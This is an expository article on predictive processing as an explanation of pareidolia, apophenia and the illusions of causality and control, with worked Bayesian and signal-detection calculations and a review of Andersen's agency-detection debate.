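# Predictive processing as an explanation of pareidolia, the illusion of control and related errors

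## The errors and the theory proposed to explain them

Predictive processing is a theory of how the brain works, developed in neuroscience and taken up by philosophers of mind. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input with an internal model of the world. It then uses the prediction errors, the differences between the predicted and the actual input, to revise the model or guide action. Supporters argue that, besides ordinary seeing and hearing, the theory explains why healthy people see faces in clouds, hear voices in the noise of a fan and believe that they influence chance events. Psychologists had studied most of these errors for decades before anyone connected them with prediction, and they have their own explanations.

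### The errors

Apophenia, the broadest of the terms, is the tendency to find meaningful patterns or connections where there are none, as when a roulette player finds a pattern in the last twenty results. The word began in psychiatry with a much narrower meaning. Merriam-Webster's entry for *apophenia* traces it to *Apophänie*, which the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced in a 1958 book on the onset of schizophrenia. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarizes Conrad's model, in which the illness often begins with a phase of unbearable suspense, like an actor's tension before going on stage. The patient feels more and more that whatever is about to happen is directed at them. Apophany follows when the patient experiences a delusional meaning as a revelation, which relieves the dread.

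Later writers extended the word "apophenia" to people who are not ill, a sense that Merriam-Webster first records in 1999. Personality psychologists now treat apophenia as a trait that varies across the general population. In *The neuromodulator of exploration* the term covers mild experiences related to psychotic symptoms, such as magical ideas and odd perceptions, and people with more of the trait also see meaningful patterns in noisy or random images more often.

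Pareidolia, the perceptual form of apophenia, is seeing or hearing something meaningful, often a face, in an object or in noise. The German psychiatrist Karl Ludwig Kahlbaum introduced the term in 1866, almost a century before Conrad introduced "apophenia". The headlights and grille of a car, for example, can look like a grin. Someone who sees the grin normally knows they are looking at a car, so pareidolia need not involve a false belief.

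The illusion of causality is the judgement that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Someone watches several friends take a remedy for back pain, sees them get better and concludes that the remedy works, although back pain often passes by itself. To determine how wrong such a judgement is, researchers usually measure the true relation by the contingency, ΔP, which is the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) give invented figures for a useless pill, in which 80 of 100 patients who take it recover, as do 80 of 100 who do not.

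ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

The pill does nothing, but anyone who follows these patients sees 80 of them take it and recover. In a typical experiment, researchers show participants 40 to 50 such patient records, one at a time, and then ask them to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. When ΔP is zero, the correct rating is 0, but participants often give a higher one.

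When the supposed cause of an event is a person's own action, psychologists call the error an illusion of control. The person overestimates their influence over the event, or believes they influence it when they do not. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give the example of a person late for a meeting who hammers on a lift's "door close" button while knowing that it has not worked for some time. The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she defined it as expecting a higher probability of success than the objective odds justify, and predicted that it would appear when a game of chance has features of games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement.

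In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets that carried pictures of football players. 27 workers picked their own ticket and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. This gap is weaker evidence for an illusion of control than its fame suggests, because people may ask more for a ticket that shows a player they like, or may fear regretting the sale if the ticket wins. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing among equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to win.

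Langer's definition concerns how likely people think they are to succeed, while the definition based on contingency (ΔP) concerns whether their action makes any difference. A lottery player can feel lucky without believing that picking the ticket affected the draw. Matute and colleagues treat the illusion of control as one case of the illusion of causality, which allows researchers to study both with the same task, but *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* presents this classification as an assumption.

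### How predictive processing works

The theory starts from the problem that the senses register only effects, such as a pattern of light on the retina, and many different scenes could produce the same pattern. Reasoning backwards from effect to cause therefore has no unique answer. Reasoning forwards is easier, because if we know what object is present and where it is, we can predict fairly well what light will reach the eye. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer on the theory, illustrate forward reasoning with a teacher who finds an anonymous note on the desk, written with a fountain pen in blue ink. Only three students own such pens, and each uses a different brand of ink. The teacher supposes that student A is the culprit, has A write out the same message and compares the ink. If the inks differ, the teacher drops A and tries B.

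According to this theory, an internal model in the brain has the teacher's role. It encodes how causes in the world produce sensory signals, so it can generate the signals that a supposed cause would produce. Unlike the teacher's comparison, which only rules out a suspect, a prediction error in the brain also carries information about how to improve the brain's estimate of the cause.

The model is a hierarchy with many levels. Low levels represent small, quickly changing features, such as an edge at one spot in the visual field, and higher levels represent larger, more lasting ones, such as a face. Each level sends predictions to the level below. When a high level represents a face, it predicts two eyes above a mouth, and the levels beneath translate this into dark patches and curves at particular places. Each level compares the prediction it receives with its own activity and sends only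 the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The error changes the estimate at the level above, which then sends down a new prediction. This repeats until little error remains, and the state in which the hierarchy settles is what the person perceives. Recurring errors also change the model itself, and this slower change is learning.

A mismatch between what a person expects and what they see is less informative at dusk than at noon, because the eyes are less reliable in poor light. The theory therefore holds that the brain assigns each signal and each prior expectation a precision, which is its estimated reliability. The higher the precision of a prediction error, the more it changes the brain's estimate. Many proponents identify attention with this adjustment of precision. They also extend the theory to movement, since a person can remove an error by acting until the input fits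 the prediction (active inference).

According to predictive processing, the brain's own predictions shape perception all the time, in clear conditions as well as poor ones. Wiese and Metzinger even describe the brain's processing as "a controlled online hallucination". Much of the theory's appeal as an explanation of pareidolia is that one process produces both accurate and mistaken perceptions, so no special faculty for making errors is necessary.

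The central idea goes back to the 1860s, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people judge what objects surround them through unconscious activity whose result resembles an inference from an effect on the nerves to its cause. In 1980 the British psychologist Richard Gregory similarly described perceptions as hypotheses. The practice of sending only errors came from engineering. In the 1950s engineers at Bell Laboratories worked out how to compress a signal by transmitting only its differences from what the receiver could already predict. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard combined the two ideas in 1999 in a computer model of the visual cortex. After training on thousands of image patches from five natural scenes, the model's first level responded to edges and bars and its second to combinations of them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston then extended the theory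 to action and, eventually, to how living things keep themselves alive. In 2013 two philosophers brought it to a much larger readership, Andy Clark in a long article on the brain as a prediction machine and Jakob Hohwy in the book *The Predictive Mind*.

### Weighing expectation against evidence

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. For two competing hypotheses it takes a simple form:

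posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the present evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. Suppose a woman at home thinks she hears her name in the hum of a fan, and such a sound is five times as probable if somebody is calling as it is if only the fan is running. If she puts the prior odds of a call at 1 to 20, the posterior odds are 5 to 20, a probability of 20%. If she is waiting for a friend and puts the prior odds at 1 to 1, the same sound gives posterior odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

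Often the question concerns a quantity, such as a distance. When the uncertainty in both the prior estimate and the sensory reading follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule turns into an average weighted by precision, which is formally the inverse of the variance:

combined estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + reading precision × reading) ÷ (prior precision + reading precision)

If a prior estimate of 10 has precision 1 and a reading of 20 has precision 4, the combined estimate is (10 + 80) ÷ 5 = 18, close to the reading. If the reading's precision falls to 0.25, as it might in fog, the estimate becomes (10 + 5) ÷ 1.25 = 12, close to the prior. The prediction error is 10 in both cases, but the estimate moves by four fifths of it in the first and one fifth in the second.

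The estimate is also 12 if the reading has precision 1 and the prior has precision 4, because only the ratio of the two precisions affects it. A perception that leans towards expectation can therefore come from a very confident prior or from a poor signal, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which. The combined estimate is more certain with the confident prior, because its precision is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5 in that case and 1.25 with the poor signal.

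The arithmetic so far illustrates a fairly modest claim, that people weigh priors against evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Predictive processing adds the stronger claim that the brain does this by exchanging predictions and errors between levels. In the first example, suppose the estimate starts at the prior, 10. The reading of 20 pulls it up with a strength of 4 × (20 − estimate), and the prior pulls it back with a strength of 1 × (estimate − 10). If the estimate moves by a tenth of the net pull at each step, it goes from 10 to 14, then to 16, 17 and 17.5, and eventually settles at 18, where the two pulls are equal. A brain that calculated the average in a single operation would also arrive at 18, so behaviour that fits Bayes' rule is not, on its own, evidence for the exchange of errors.

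Wiese and Metzinger give a reason to expect such an exchange. Exact Bayesian calculation can be too demanding, and some of the methods that approximate it work by reducing prediction error. This makes the scheme a sensible design for a brain, but does not show that brains use it. They also class predictive processing as a computational theory, not directly a theory of neurons. A common proposal places error-signalling neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and predicting neurons in the deeper ones, but neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on this.

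### Measuring false perceptions

In many of the experiments, the researcher presents noise, sometimes with a face or a word hidden in it, and the participant answers "yes" or "no" to whether one is there. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* illustrates the four possible results with a radiologist who looks for tumours in scans. Reporting a tumour that is there is a hit, overlooking it is a miss, correctly reporting none is a correct rejection, and reporting one that is not there is a false alarm. Pareidolia in the laboratory amounts to a false alarm, because the participant reports a face or a word that is not in the noise.

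Counting false alarms is not enough, because a person can produce many of them by seeing badly or by saying "yes" readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every trial yields some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that a real signal shifts this curve upwards. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute such measures from the responses:

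d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A c of zero means no bias, and lower values mean more "yes" answers. The first observer below comes from WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial. The other two are for comparison.

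| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 0.817 | 0.183 | 1.81 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |

A gives far more false alarms than B but tells signal from noise equally well. C has no bias but gives as many false alarms as A because it is less sensitive.

Priors affect responses through the criterion, c. An ideal observer with A's sensitivity who knew that two trials in three contained a signal would set c at −0.38, the same as A's. But according to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, observers can also adjust c to the payoffs. An observer with the same sensitivity who expected signals on half the trials, but for whom a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, would also do best with c at −0.38. A strong expectation of faces would therefore produce a low c, but a low c does not establish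 that an expectation produced it, or that the person saw a face instead of merely answering "yes".

### What is in dispute

Researchers have not settled what causes each error. Some attribute pareidolia to priors that carry too much weight against the evidence (the strong-prior account), while others point to an evolved readiness to detect agents such as people and animals. On the illusion of control, Clark and Wohl wrote in 2021 that the mechanisms "remain elusive". It is also unclear whether the errors share a cause. *Connecting the dots* found surprisingly little direct evidence for the common assumption that conspiracy beliefs and supernatural beliefs both grow out of seeing patterns in randomness. In its first study, both kinds of belief and the tendency to see such patterns were correlated, which is consistent with a shared cause but does not establish one. Researchers also dispute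 whether predictive processing can be tested. If they may choose priors and precisions after seeing the results, they can fit a great many results. Wiese and Metzinger concede that the features they list for the theory amount to "a semantic cluster" without a strict definition.

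## How predictive processing explains seeing patterns that are not there

Supporters of predictive processing argue that people see a pattern that is not there when the brain gives that pattern a high prior probability and the sensory input is too unreliable to outweigh it.

### One patch of shadow, two priors

Suppose a patch of shadow on a wall is three times as likely to appear when a face is there as when none is. Someone who expects nobody to be there starts with a prior probability of 0.1 for a face, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. Someone who has heard that a friend is hiding in the room starts with a prior of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The same patch then gives posterior odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

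Supporters of the theory add that a person consciously experiences whichever hypothesis ends up most probable. If so, the person who expected nobody sees a shadow and the one looking for a friend sees a face, although the same light reached both.

Once somebody switches on a lamp, the view of the bare wall is only 0.02 times as probable with a face there as without one. Even a person with a prior of 0.9 for a face, or odds of 9 to 1, ends up with odds of 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 0.15. The clear evidence outweighs an expectation that would have been strong enough to make the person see a face in the dark.

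### When false patterns should appear

The signal detection measures turn this into error rates. An observer who always reports the more probable hypothesis will place the criterion at

c = ln(odds against a face) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the resulting false-alarm rates for poor images, where the observer's sensitivity (d′) is 1, and for clear ones, where it is 3.

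| Prior probability of a face | False alarms, poor images | False alarms, clear images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 13% |

False alarms rise with expectation in both columns, but far more when the images are poor. Raising the prior from 0.25 to 0.75 adds nearly 70 percentage points to the false alarm rate with poor images and only 10 with clear ones. Poor images alone do not bias the observer towards seeing faces. With a prior of 0.5, an observer looking at poor images misses 31% of the real faces and reports a face in 31% of the images without one.

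What people see should also depend on what they expect. *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy* (2024) gives the example of someone who mistakes a distant stranger for a friend because of the stranger's clothes. Someone expecting a delivery might mistake the same stranger for the courier.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that threat or importance alone should not make anyone see a pattern more often, because Bayes' rule has no term for how much a hypothesis matters. A hiker who is terrified of bears but knows that none live in the region should see bears no more often than a calm hiker with the same knowledge. News that a bear has escaped from a zoo should make both hikers see bears more often. The prediction covers only what people see. It can still be sensible to act on weaker evidence when missing a threat would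 do serious harm, so the frightened hiker might reasonably run from a shape that looks like a boulder.

### Andersen's model of agency detection

In *Predictive coding in agency detection* (2017), Marc Andersen applied this reasoning to the experience of noticing a person, animal or spirit that is not there. In the cognitive science of religion, the usual explanation for this experience was the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), an evolved module that over-detects agents because missing one would be harmful.

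One of Andersen's objections was that nobody had specified how the device works, which made it hard to predict when it would misfire. Its supporters also had to explain how it could raise so many false alarms and still be accurate enough for people to hunt large game together.

The other objection came from experiments. If people interpret unclear input on the principle of "better safe than sorry", they should choose the agent more often as an image gets noisier. Michiel van Elk and colleagues asked people to sort noisy pictures into faces and houses, or to find a walking figure among moving dots, and found no such shift. Andersen argued that predictive processing explains this result. As noise increases, a face and a house come to explain the image about equally well, so the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and the answer depends mostly on the prior. The participants saw as many faces as houses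 and had no reason to expect one more than the other, so their answers should split evenly.

In Andersen's model, people falsely detect agents when imprecise input combines with a high prior for agents. Someone whose shoe bumps into something in a snake pit at night will probably feel a snake, and in a quarry the same bump will feel like a stone. In Andersen's most detailed example, a person is alone in a dark forest after hearing on the radio that a serial killer is in the area. The darkness lowers the precision of the input and the news raises the prior, so the person mistakes a rustle in the bushes for a lurking murderer. The news would also frighten the person, so this example cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of fear. The quarry is a better illustration because the expected object is harmless and not an agent.

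Andersen proposed an experiment to separate the two theories. Participants in a virtual landscape, either clear or foggy, would press a button whenever they detected an agent, although the landscape contained none. Other participants would look for something that is not an agent, such as tumbleweed. According to Andersen, both theories predict more false detections of agents in fog, but only predictive processing predicts more false detections of tumbleweed. A defender of HADD could reply that fog causes mistakes of every kind, but more of them about agents. The informative comparison is therefore how much each kind of false alarm rises when participants expect agents and tumbleweed equally.

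Andersen also argued that, under predictive processing, participants led to expect many agents should report more of them at first. Everyone's reports should then fall towards zero as they learn that the landscape is empty. The fall should be slower in fog, where the brain gives less weight to the evidence of emptiness. By contrast, Andersen took HADD to predict a steady rate of false alarms that is always higher in fog.

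### How religion and culture supply priors

If the brain does not treat agents specially, it is puzzling that nearly every culture has gods, ghosts or ancestor spirits. Andersen answered by separating how ideas about spirits spread from the experience of meeting one. Most believers have never perceived a god; they learned their religion from family and community. Ideas about spirits can spread without any mistake in perception, because they are memorable and because a being that knows people's secrets is relevant to daily life.

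Holding such ideas can shape what people perceive. A tradition that teaches that ghosts haunt certain houses, or that ancestors visit burial grounds, in effect gives its followers a prior for those places. Andersen described guided practice as another source of priors, citing evangelical Christians who learn through repeated prayer to interpret ambiguous bodily sensations as the presence of God. When a tingle matches what a believer has learned to expect of the Holy Spirit, the expectation grows stronger, and eventually the believer may feel the presence without guidance.

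Many of the traditions that raise the prior also weaken the sensory input. People pray and meditate with their eyes closed in quiet surroundings, and some rituals take place at night or in seclusion. The resulting experiences confirm the teaching, which then raises the prior for the next person. Andersen extended the idea beyond the perception of agents to Reiki, in which a healer holds their hands just above the patient's body and the patient feels a flow of energy. Patients who expect to feel something when hands come near may feel it without any touch.

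People normally correct such errors by checking. Someone who hears tapping at the window and fears a burglar can get up and find that it was a branch. Belief in a false agent should therefore last only when the person cannot check, does not want to, or expects the agent to vanish. Andersen suggested that this is why spirits are so often described as invisible or elusive and why ghosts are said to appear at night, since ideas that anyone could check in daylight would have died out. The suggestion is plausible but hard to confirm, as people may also set ghost stories at night because darkness frightens them.

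### The commentaries and Andersen's reply

The journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior* published the article with six commentaries and a reply. Several commentators pointed out that priors can come from evolution as well as experience. Egil Asprem's commentary and the one by Maij and van Elk both used the "dark room" problem, the objection that a creature that sought only to avoid prediction errors would sit in a dark room forever. The usual answer is that animals are born expecting light, food and movement. Evolution might equally have given them a raised prior for agents. Granqvist and Nkara noted that a theorist could set this prior so high that no experience would change it, which would merely restate the old module in mathematical terms.

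Andersen accepted that people may have an evolved prior for agents, but asked for evidence of one. People do mistake boulders for bears, but they also mistake "paper for plastic, lizards for leaves, and cats for cushions", and nobody had shown that they mistake things for agents more often than they make other errors. Andersen compared such a prior to the assumption that light comes from above. Chickens seem to have that assumption hard-wired and become confused in cages lit from below, while humans quickly adapt. The comparison counts against a rigid module, but an assumption can be inborn and still adjustable. Andersen granted that the human assumption about light may well be inborn, and Asprem had proposed an inborn prior for agents that culture can strengthen or weaken.

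The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, whose theory of religion inspired HADD, objected that the experiments had compared believers with sceptics, or measured whether thoughts of supernatural beings affect perception, and that none had been designed to test whether people favour agents by default. Andersen replied that a default preference should have appeared in the answers anyway. That is a reasonable inference about conscious judgements, but Maij and van Elk suggested that an evolved bias might show up only in fast bodily reactions, such as sweating or flinching. They also mentioned early observations from their own virtual-reality experiments, in which participants often detected agents that were not there, especially in threatening surroundings. Andersen answered that HADD's supporters had always meant conscious perceptions, and that fear might increase false alarms about every kind of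 danger. For example, someone in a city during a hurricane may be more likely to imagine falling bricks than people.

Sasaki and Cohen (2017), in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, asked where the brain gets its hypotheses. An unclear shape is compatible with endlessly many, including that it is a relative, that it weighs more than the observer, or that it costs less than ten dollars. They argued that "agent" comes to mind so fast because a specialized mechanism supplies it. Andersen replied that priors determine which hypothesis the brain settles on, and that agents are easy to learn about because they move in ways that nothing else does. But priors only rank hypotheses already under consideration, so this reply works only if learning can also create hypotheses. The philosopher Andy Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*,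 describes how learning might do this. A system that keeps trying to predict its input improves by finding the lasting causes behind it, such as cats and tables, just as someone who keeps guessing the next word of a sentence eventually learns grammar. This explains how a hypothesis could arise, but not why people consider "agent" so quickly.

Sasaki and Cohen also argued that a truly Bayesian learner who had never met a ghost would eventually stop seeing them. Andersen replied that people see ghosts in the dark, where the brain expects poor input and so discounts prediction errors, which means the mistake is never corrected. Andersen added that the expectation of ghosts may even grow with each mistake. Bayes' rule supports the discounting but not the growth, because evidence that the brain treats as worthless has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. For the prior to grow,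 the brain would have to count its own uncertain conclusion ("probably a ghost") as a confirmed sighting, which is an additional assumption and a departure from ideal inference.

Aiyana Willard welcomed the model but thought it implied too much. If only learned expectations distinguish falsely detecting a ghost from falsely detecting an avalanche, Willard argued, then agency detection has no special part in explaining religion. Andersen replied that falsely detecting an agent has special consequences, since people react very differently to a noise they attribute to a burglar than to one they attribute to the refrigerator. This gives researchers a reason to study false detections of agents, but it does not answer the harder question of why so many cultures came to expect gods.

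### From pareidolia to hallucination

A hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no corresponding object. In *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, Dolcini (2025) describes pareidolia as a similar experience, although a person with pareidolia is looking at something real, such as a curtain or a cloud. If the two lie on one scale, a stronger form of the mechanism that makes a shadow look like a face might make someone see a face on an empty wall.

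This is the strong-prior account of hallucinations. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* traces it to papers of the 2000s, which proposed that hallucinations result from overly precise priors combined with noisy input. In the shadow example, where the evidence has a ratio of 0.02, a face becomes the more probable hypothesis only if its prior exceeds 0.98. A brain could reach the same result with a weaker prior by underrating the evidence. If it treated the ratio of 0.02 as 0.5, a prior of 0.9 would give a face a probability of 0.82.

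Researchers have used both routes to explain hallucinations. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* emphasises the prior, which becomes so precise that it overrides the absence of any sound or image. *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* reports an explanation of visual hallucinations in Parkinson's disease that starts from the sensory evidence. In a decision task, patients with hallucinations processed visual information slowly and inefficiently, and the researchers suggested that the brain therefore discounts what the eyes deliver and relies on expectation. Dolcini describes a similar proposal for people who lose sensory input through injury or impairment, such as patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who see vivid images after losing part of their sight.

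*Hallucinations both in and out of context* simulates a listener that expects to hear a word of a song whenever it chooses to listen. When the researchers lowered the precision of its hearing, silence could not correct this expectation, and the listener "heard" words when there was no sound. When they also altered its model of which word follows which, it heard the wrong words. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce voices, including ones that do not fit the context, but it does not show that patients' brains work this way.

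Other researchers explain hallucinations by priors that are too weak, and *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) reports evidence for both views. Some hallucinations also seem to depend little on expectation. Flickering light, migraine and certain drugs make people see recurring geometric patterns, which according to Dolcini probably reflect how the visual cortex is organized. Expectation is a more promising explanation for hallucinated voices, figures and faces, which people have learned to expect.

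The slogan that perception is a "controlled hallucination" rests on the continuity between seeing and hallucinating. Big Questions Online's *Is Perception a 'Controlled Hallucination'?* reports that two speakers, one of them the neuroscientist Anil Seth, defended the slogan at a 2017 conference in Cambridge. Clark prefers to call hallucination "a kind of uncontrolled perception". On this view, an experience becomes more hallucinatory the less the senses correct the brain's predictions. Clark's everyday example is feeling a phone vibrate when the pocket is empty. Somebody who carries a phone all day, and is perhaps a little anxious, expects vibrations strongly enough to mistake ordinary bodily sensations for them.

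Clark also describes the same process producing a correct result. Engineers can reduce a recording of speech to a few whistling tones, which at first sound like meaningless beeps. After hearing the original sentence once, most people hear the words clearly in the beeps. Clark concludes that perception depends mostly on expectations, but the arithmetic supports this only for poor signals like these. On the brightly lit wall, the evidence outweighed a prior of 0.9, so the amount of "hallucination" in perception depends on the quality of the input.

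### Errors that do not need a fault

On this theory, a brain that uses its input as well as possible will still make errors, so a false perception does not show that anything has gone wrong. The observer who looks at poor images with a prior of 0.5 reports a face in 31% of the images that have none. If half the images contain a face, this observer errs on 31% of all trials. A stricter criterion could cut the false alarms to 5%, but the observer would then miss 74% of the real faces and err on about 40% of trials. With input this poor, any observer who avoided most false faces would miss more of the real ones.

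A sensible prior can still mislead in a particular case. In the hollow-mask illusion, the inside of a mask looks like a normal face with the nose pointing outwards, because the viewer assumes that faces bulge outwards, as real faces do. Laboratory instructions can mislead in the same way. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, trained people on noise with real faces in it and told them that about half of the later images would contain a face, but none did. Participants who believed the instruction and reported faces were reasoning well from false information, although the researchers recognized that some may have said "yes" without seeing anything.

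Predictive processing gives its supporters a way to distinguish everyday pareidolia from illness while explaining both with one process. In everyday pareidolia, the brain's priors and precisions roughly match the world it has experienced but produce an error on a particular occasion. In the strong-prior account of illness, they no longer match, because the brain trusts its expectations more than experience justifies. *Predictive coding and hallucinations* describes the wider principle as understanding psychiatric symptoms as altered functioning within the normal system. However, judging whether an error was reasonable requires knowing what the person's prior should have been. An experimenter can control how often faces appear in a set of images, but nobody can say how often a person should expect to see one in a cloud.

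### Faces in clear view

The most familiar examples of pareidolia fit the model worst. People see a grin on a car or a face in a power socket in good light and without expecting a face. The input is precise and the situation has not raised the prior for a face, so going by the predictions above, they should see only a car or a socket.

Supporters can add a standing prior that favours faces everywhere. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (2024) describes the readiness to see faces as "a kind of default expectation" and groups it with the assumptions that light comes from above and that heads are convex. But a standing prior cannot be enough on its own, because it would have to exceed 0.98 to overrule evidence as clear as that of the lit wall, and people with such a prior would see a face in almost every ambiguous shadow.

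The front of a car has two round shapes above a wide bar. Suppose that this arrangement is ten times as probable if a face is there as if not, while the metal, glass and size together are only 0.001 times as probable. With a prior of 0.1, the arrangement alone gives a face a probability of about 0.53, and all the evidence together gives it about 0.001. A driver looking at the car seems to do both calculations, since they see a face and know that it is a car. Predictive processing must therefore include some level of the hierarchy that settles on "face" from the rough arrangement, and must explain why the levels that have recognized the car do not correct it. The tendency to see what one expects does not explain this, because the driver expects a car and still sees a face.

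Recordings from single neurons suggest that seeing illusory faces depends heavily on the sensory evidence. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) compared ten pictures of objects with illusory faces and ten ordinary pictures that people had rated equally face-like, at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Neurons that prefer faces still responded slightly more to the illusory ones. This difference did not depend on how much of a face people reported seeing. The study's main conclusion is that these neurons respond more to the parts of an object than to their arrangement as a face. A model in which the likelihood comes from such parts could accommodate the result, but the prior would then contribute little.

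*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* (2024) contrasts two explanations of pareidolia. In one, people look directly at an ambiguous object and actively interpret it as a face. In the other, the illusion is an error of automatic face detection, which human adults share with newborns and other primates and which does not require looking directly at the object. The study found an advantage for the illusion at the edge of vision, which favours automatic detection. This result does not rule out predictive processing, because vision is less precise there and a standing prior for faces would have more influence. To turn this possibility into an explanation, supporters of predictive processing would have to estimate the strength of the prior from another task and use it to predict which objects look like faces and where in the visual field they do.

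## How predictive processing explains overestimating one's control

An illusion of control is a mistake about the link between one's own action and what happens next, rather than about an object, as when someone sees a face in a power socket. A theory of perception does not automatically cover this kind of mistake. Supporters of predictive processing have extended the theory to control in two ways. The first uses a prior about control, meaning that people start with an idea of how much their actions usually matter and stay close to it when they have little evidence. The second concerns the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one is causing an action or its effect. Explaining the belief does not explain the feeling, since somebody who presses a lift button they know to be dead may still feel that they closed the doors.

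### A prior about control

Suppose that clicking a mouse sometimes makes a circle appear on a screen, and a player wants to know what share of clicks work. Before starting, the player guesses about half, and holds this guess as firmly as if they had already seen 5 successes in 10 clicks. Statisticians call this a beta prior. To update it, the player simply adds the imagined clicks to the real ones:

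estimated control = (5 + clicks that worked) ÷ (10 + clicks made)

If 3 of 20 real clicks work, the true rate is 15%, but the estimate is 8/30, or 27%. If 17 of 20 work, the true rate is 85%, but the estimate is 22/30, or 73%. The table includes other rates and a longer session.

| Share of clicks that work | Estimate after 20 clicks | Estimate after 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 5% |
| 15% | 27% | 18% |
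| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 73% | 82% |
| 100% | 83% | 95% |

The player overestimates control when it is low and underestimates it when it is high, and both errors shrink as the evidence grows.

This is the precision-weighted average in another form. The prior counts as 10 observations and the evidence as 20, so the estimate moves two thirds of the way from 50% to 15%. The player can reach the same estimate one prediction error at a time, with each click counting for less than the one before. The player expects 0.5 from the first click. If it fails, the result is 0, and the estimate falls by an eleventh of the error, to 0.45. A second failure lowers it by a twelfth of the new error, to 0.42.

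Any Bayesian account gives the same numbers, so they do not favour predictive processing over other Bayesian accounts. Collins (2016) suggests in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that imperfect information may explain the findings better than a bias does.

The starting guess of 50% is an added assumption. After the same 3 successes in 20, a player whose imagined clicks worked only 1 time in 10 would estimate 4/30, or 13%, which is slightly too low. Supporters therefore need to explain why people start high. Harris and Osman (2012), in *The illusion of control: A Bayesian perspective*, argue that past experience should incline people to see skill in some situations that chance decides. This is plausible, since most switches, handles and keys do what people expect.

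Harris and Osman also argue that underestimating one's control often does more harm than overestimating it. This separate argument is about the consequences of errors instead of priors, and it explains actions better than beliefs. Pressing a lift button is worth the effort even for someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of working, and that person has no illusion. Gossner and Steiner (2018) extend this argument in an economic model. The decision-maker in their model cannot avoid misperceiving things but has some influence over which errors to make, and the least harmful pattern of errors includes an illusion of control. This result does not depend on any exchange of predictions and prediction errors in the brain.

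### Control as a difference between two rates

In the clicking example, the player can see whether each click worked. Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether their action had an effect. Lift doors, for example, close whether or not anyone presses the button. The true measure of control is the contingency, ΔP, which here is the difference between how often the doors close promptly with a press and without one. A person has to estimate both rates, and using the same prior for both creates a problem for the theory.

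Suppose the doors close promptly after 16 of 20 presses and on 16 of 20 occasions when the person waits. Both estimates are 21/30, or 70%, so the estimated control is zero. If pressing instead raises the rate from 20% to 80%, the estimates are 30% and 70%, and the person perceives 40 percentage points of control instead of 60. When the person has equal evidence about pressing and waiting, the prior leads them to underestimate real control but not to perceive control that doesn't exist.

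Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz (2018), in *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?*, tested 51 finance students on a task of this kind. The students tried to make a simulated share price rise by holding the cursor over a circle. Depending on the round, this changed the chance of a rise by 20 or 40 percentage points in either direction, or did nothing. After each round they estimated how often the price rose with and without steering. Their estimates leaned towards 50%. In one round the price rose 66% of the time with steering and 24% without, but the students estimated 52% and 41%. In the three rounds without control, they showed no positive illusion of control. The researchers attribute this to the students' training in share-price models and to the frequent feedback, but the arithmetic above gives the same result for anyone whose prior pulls both rates equally.

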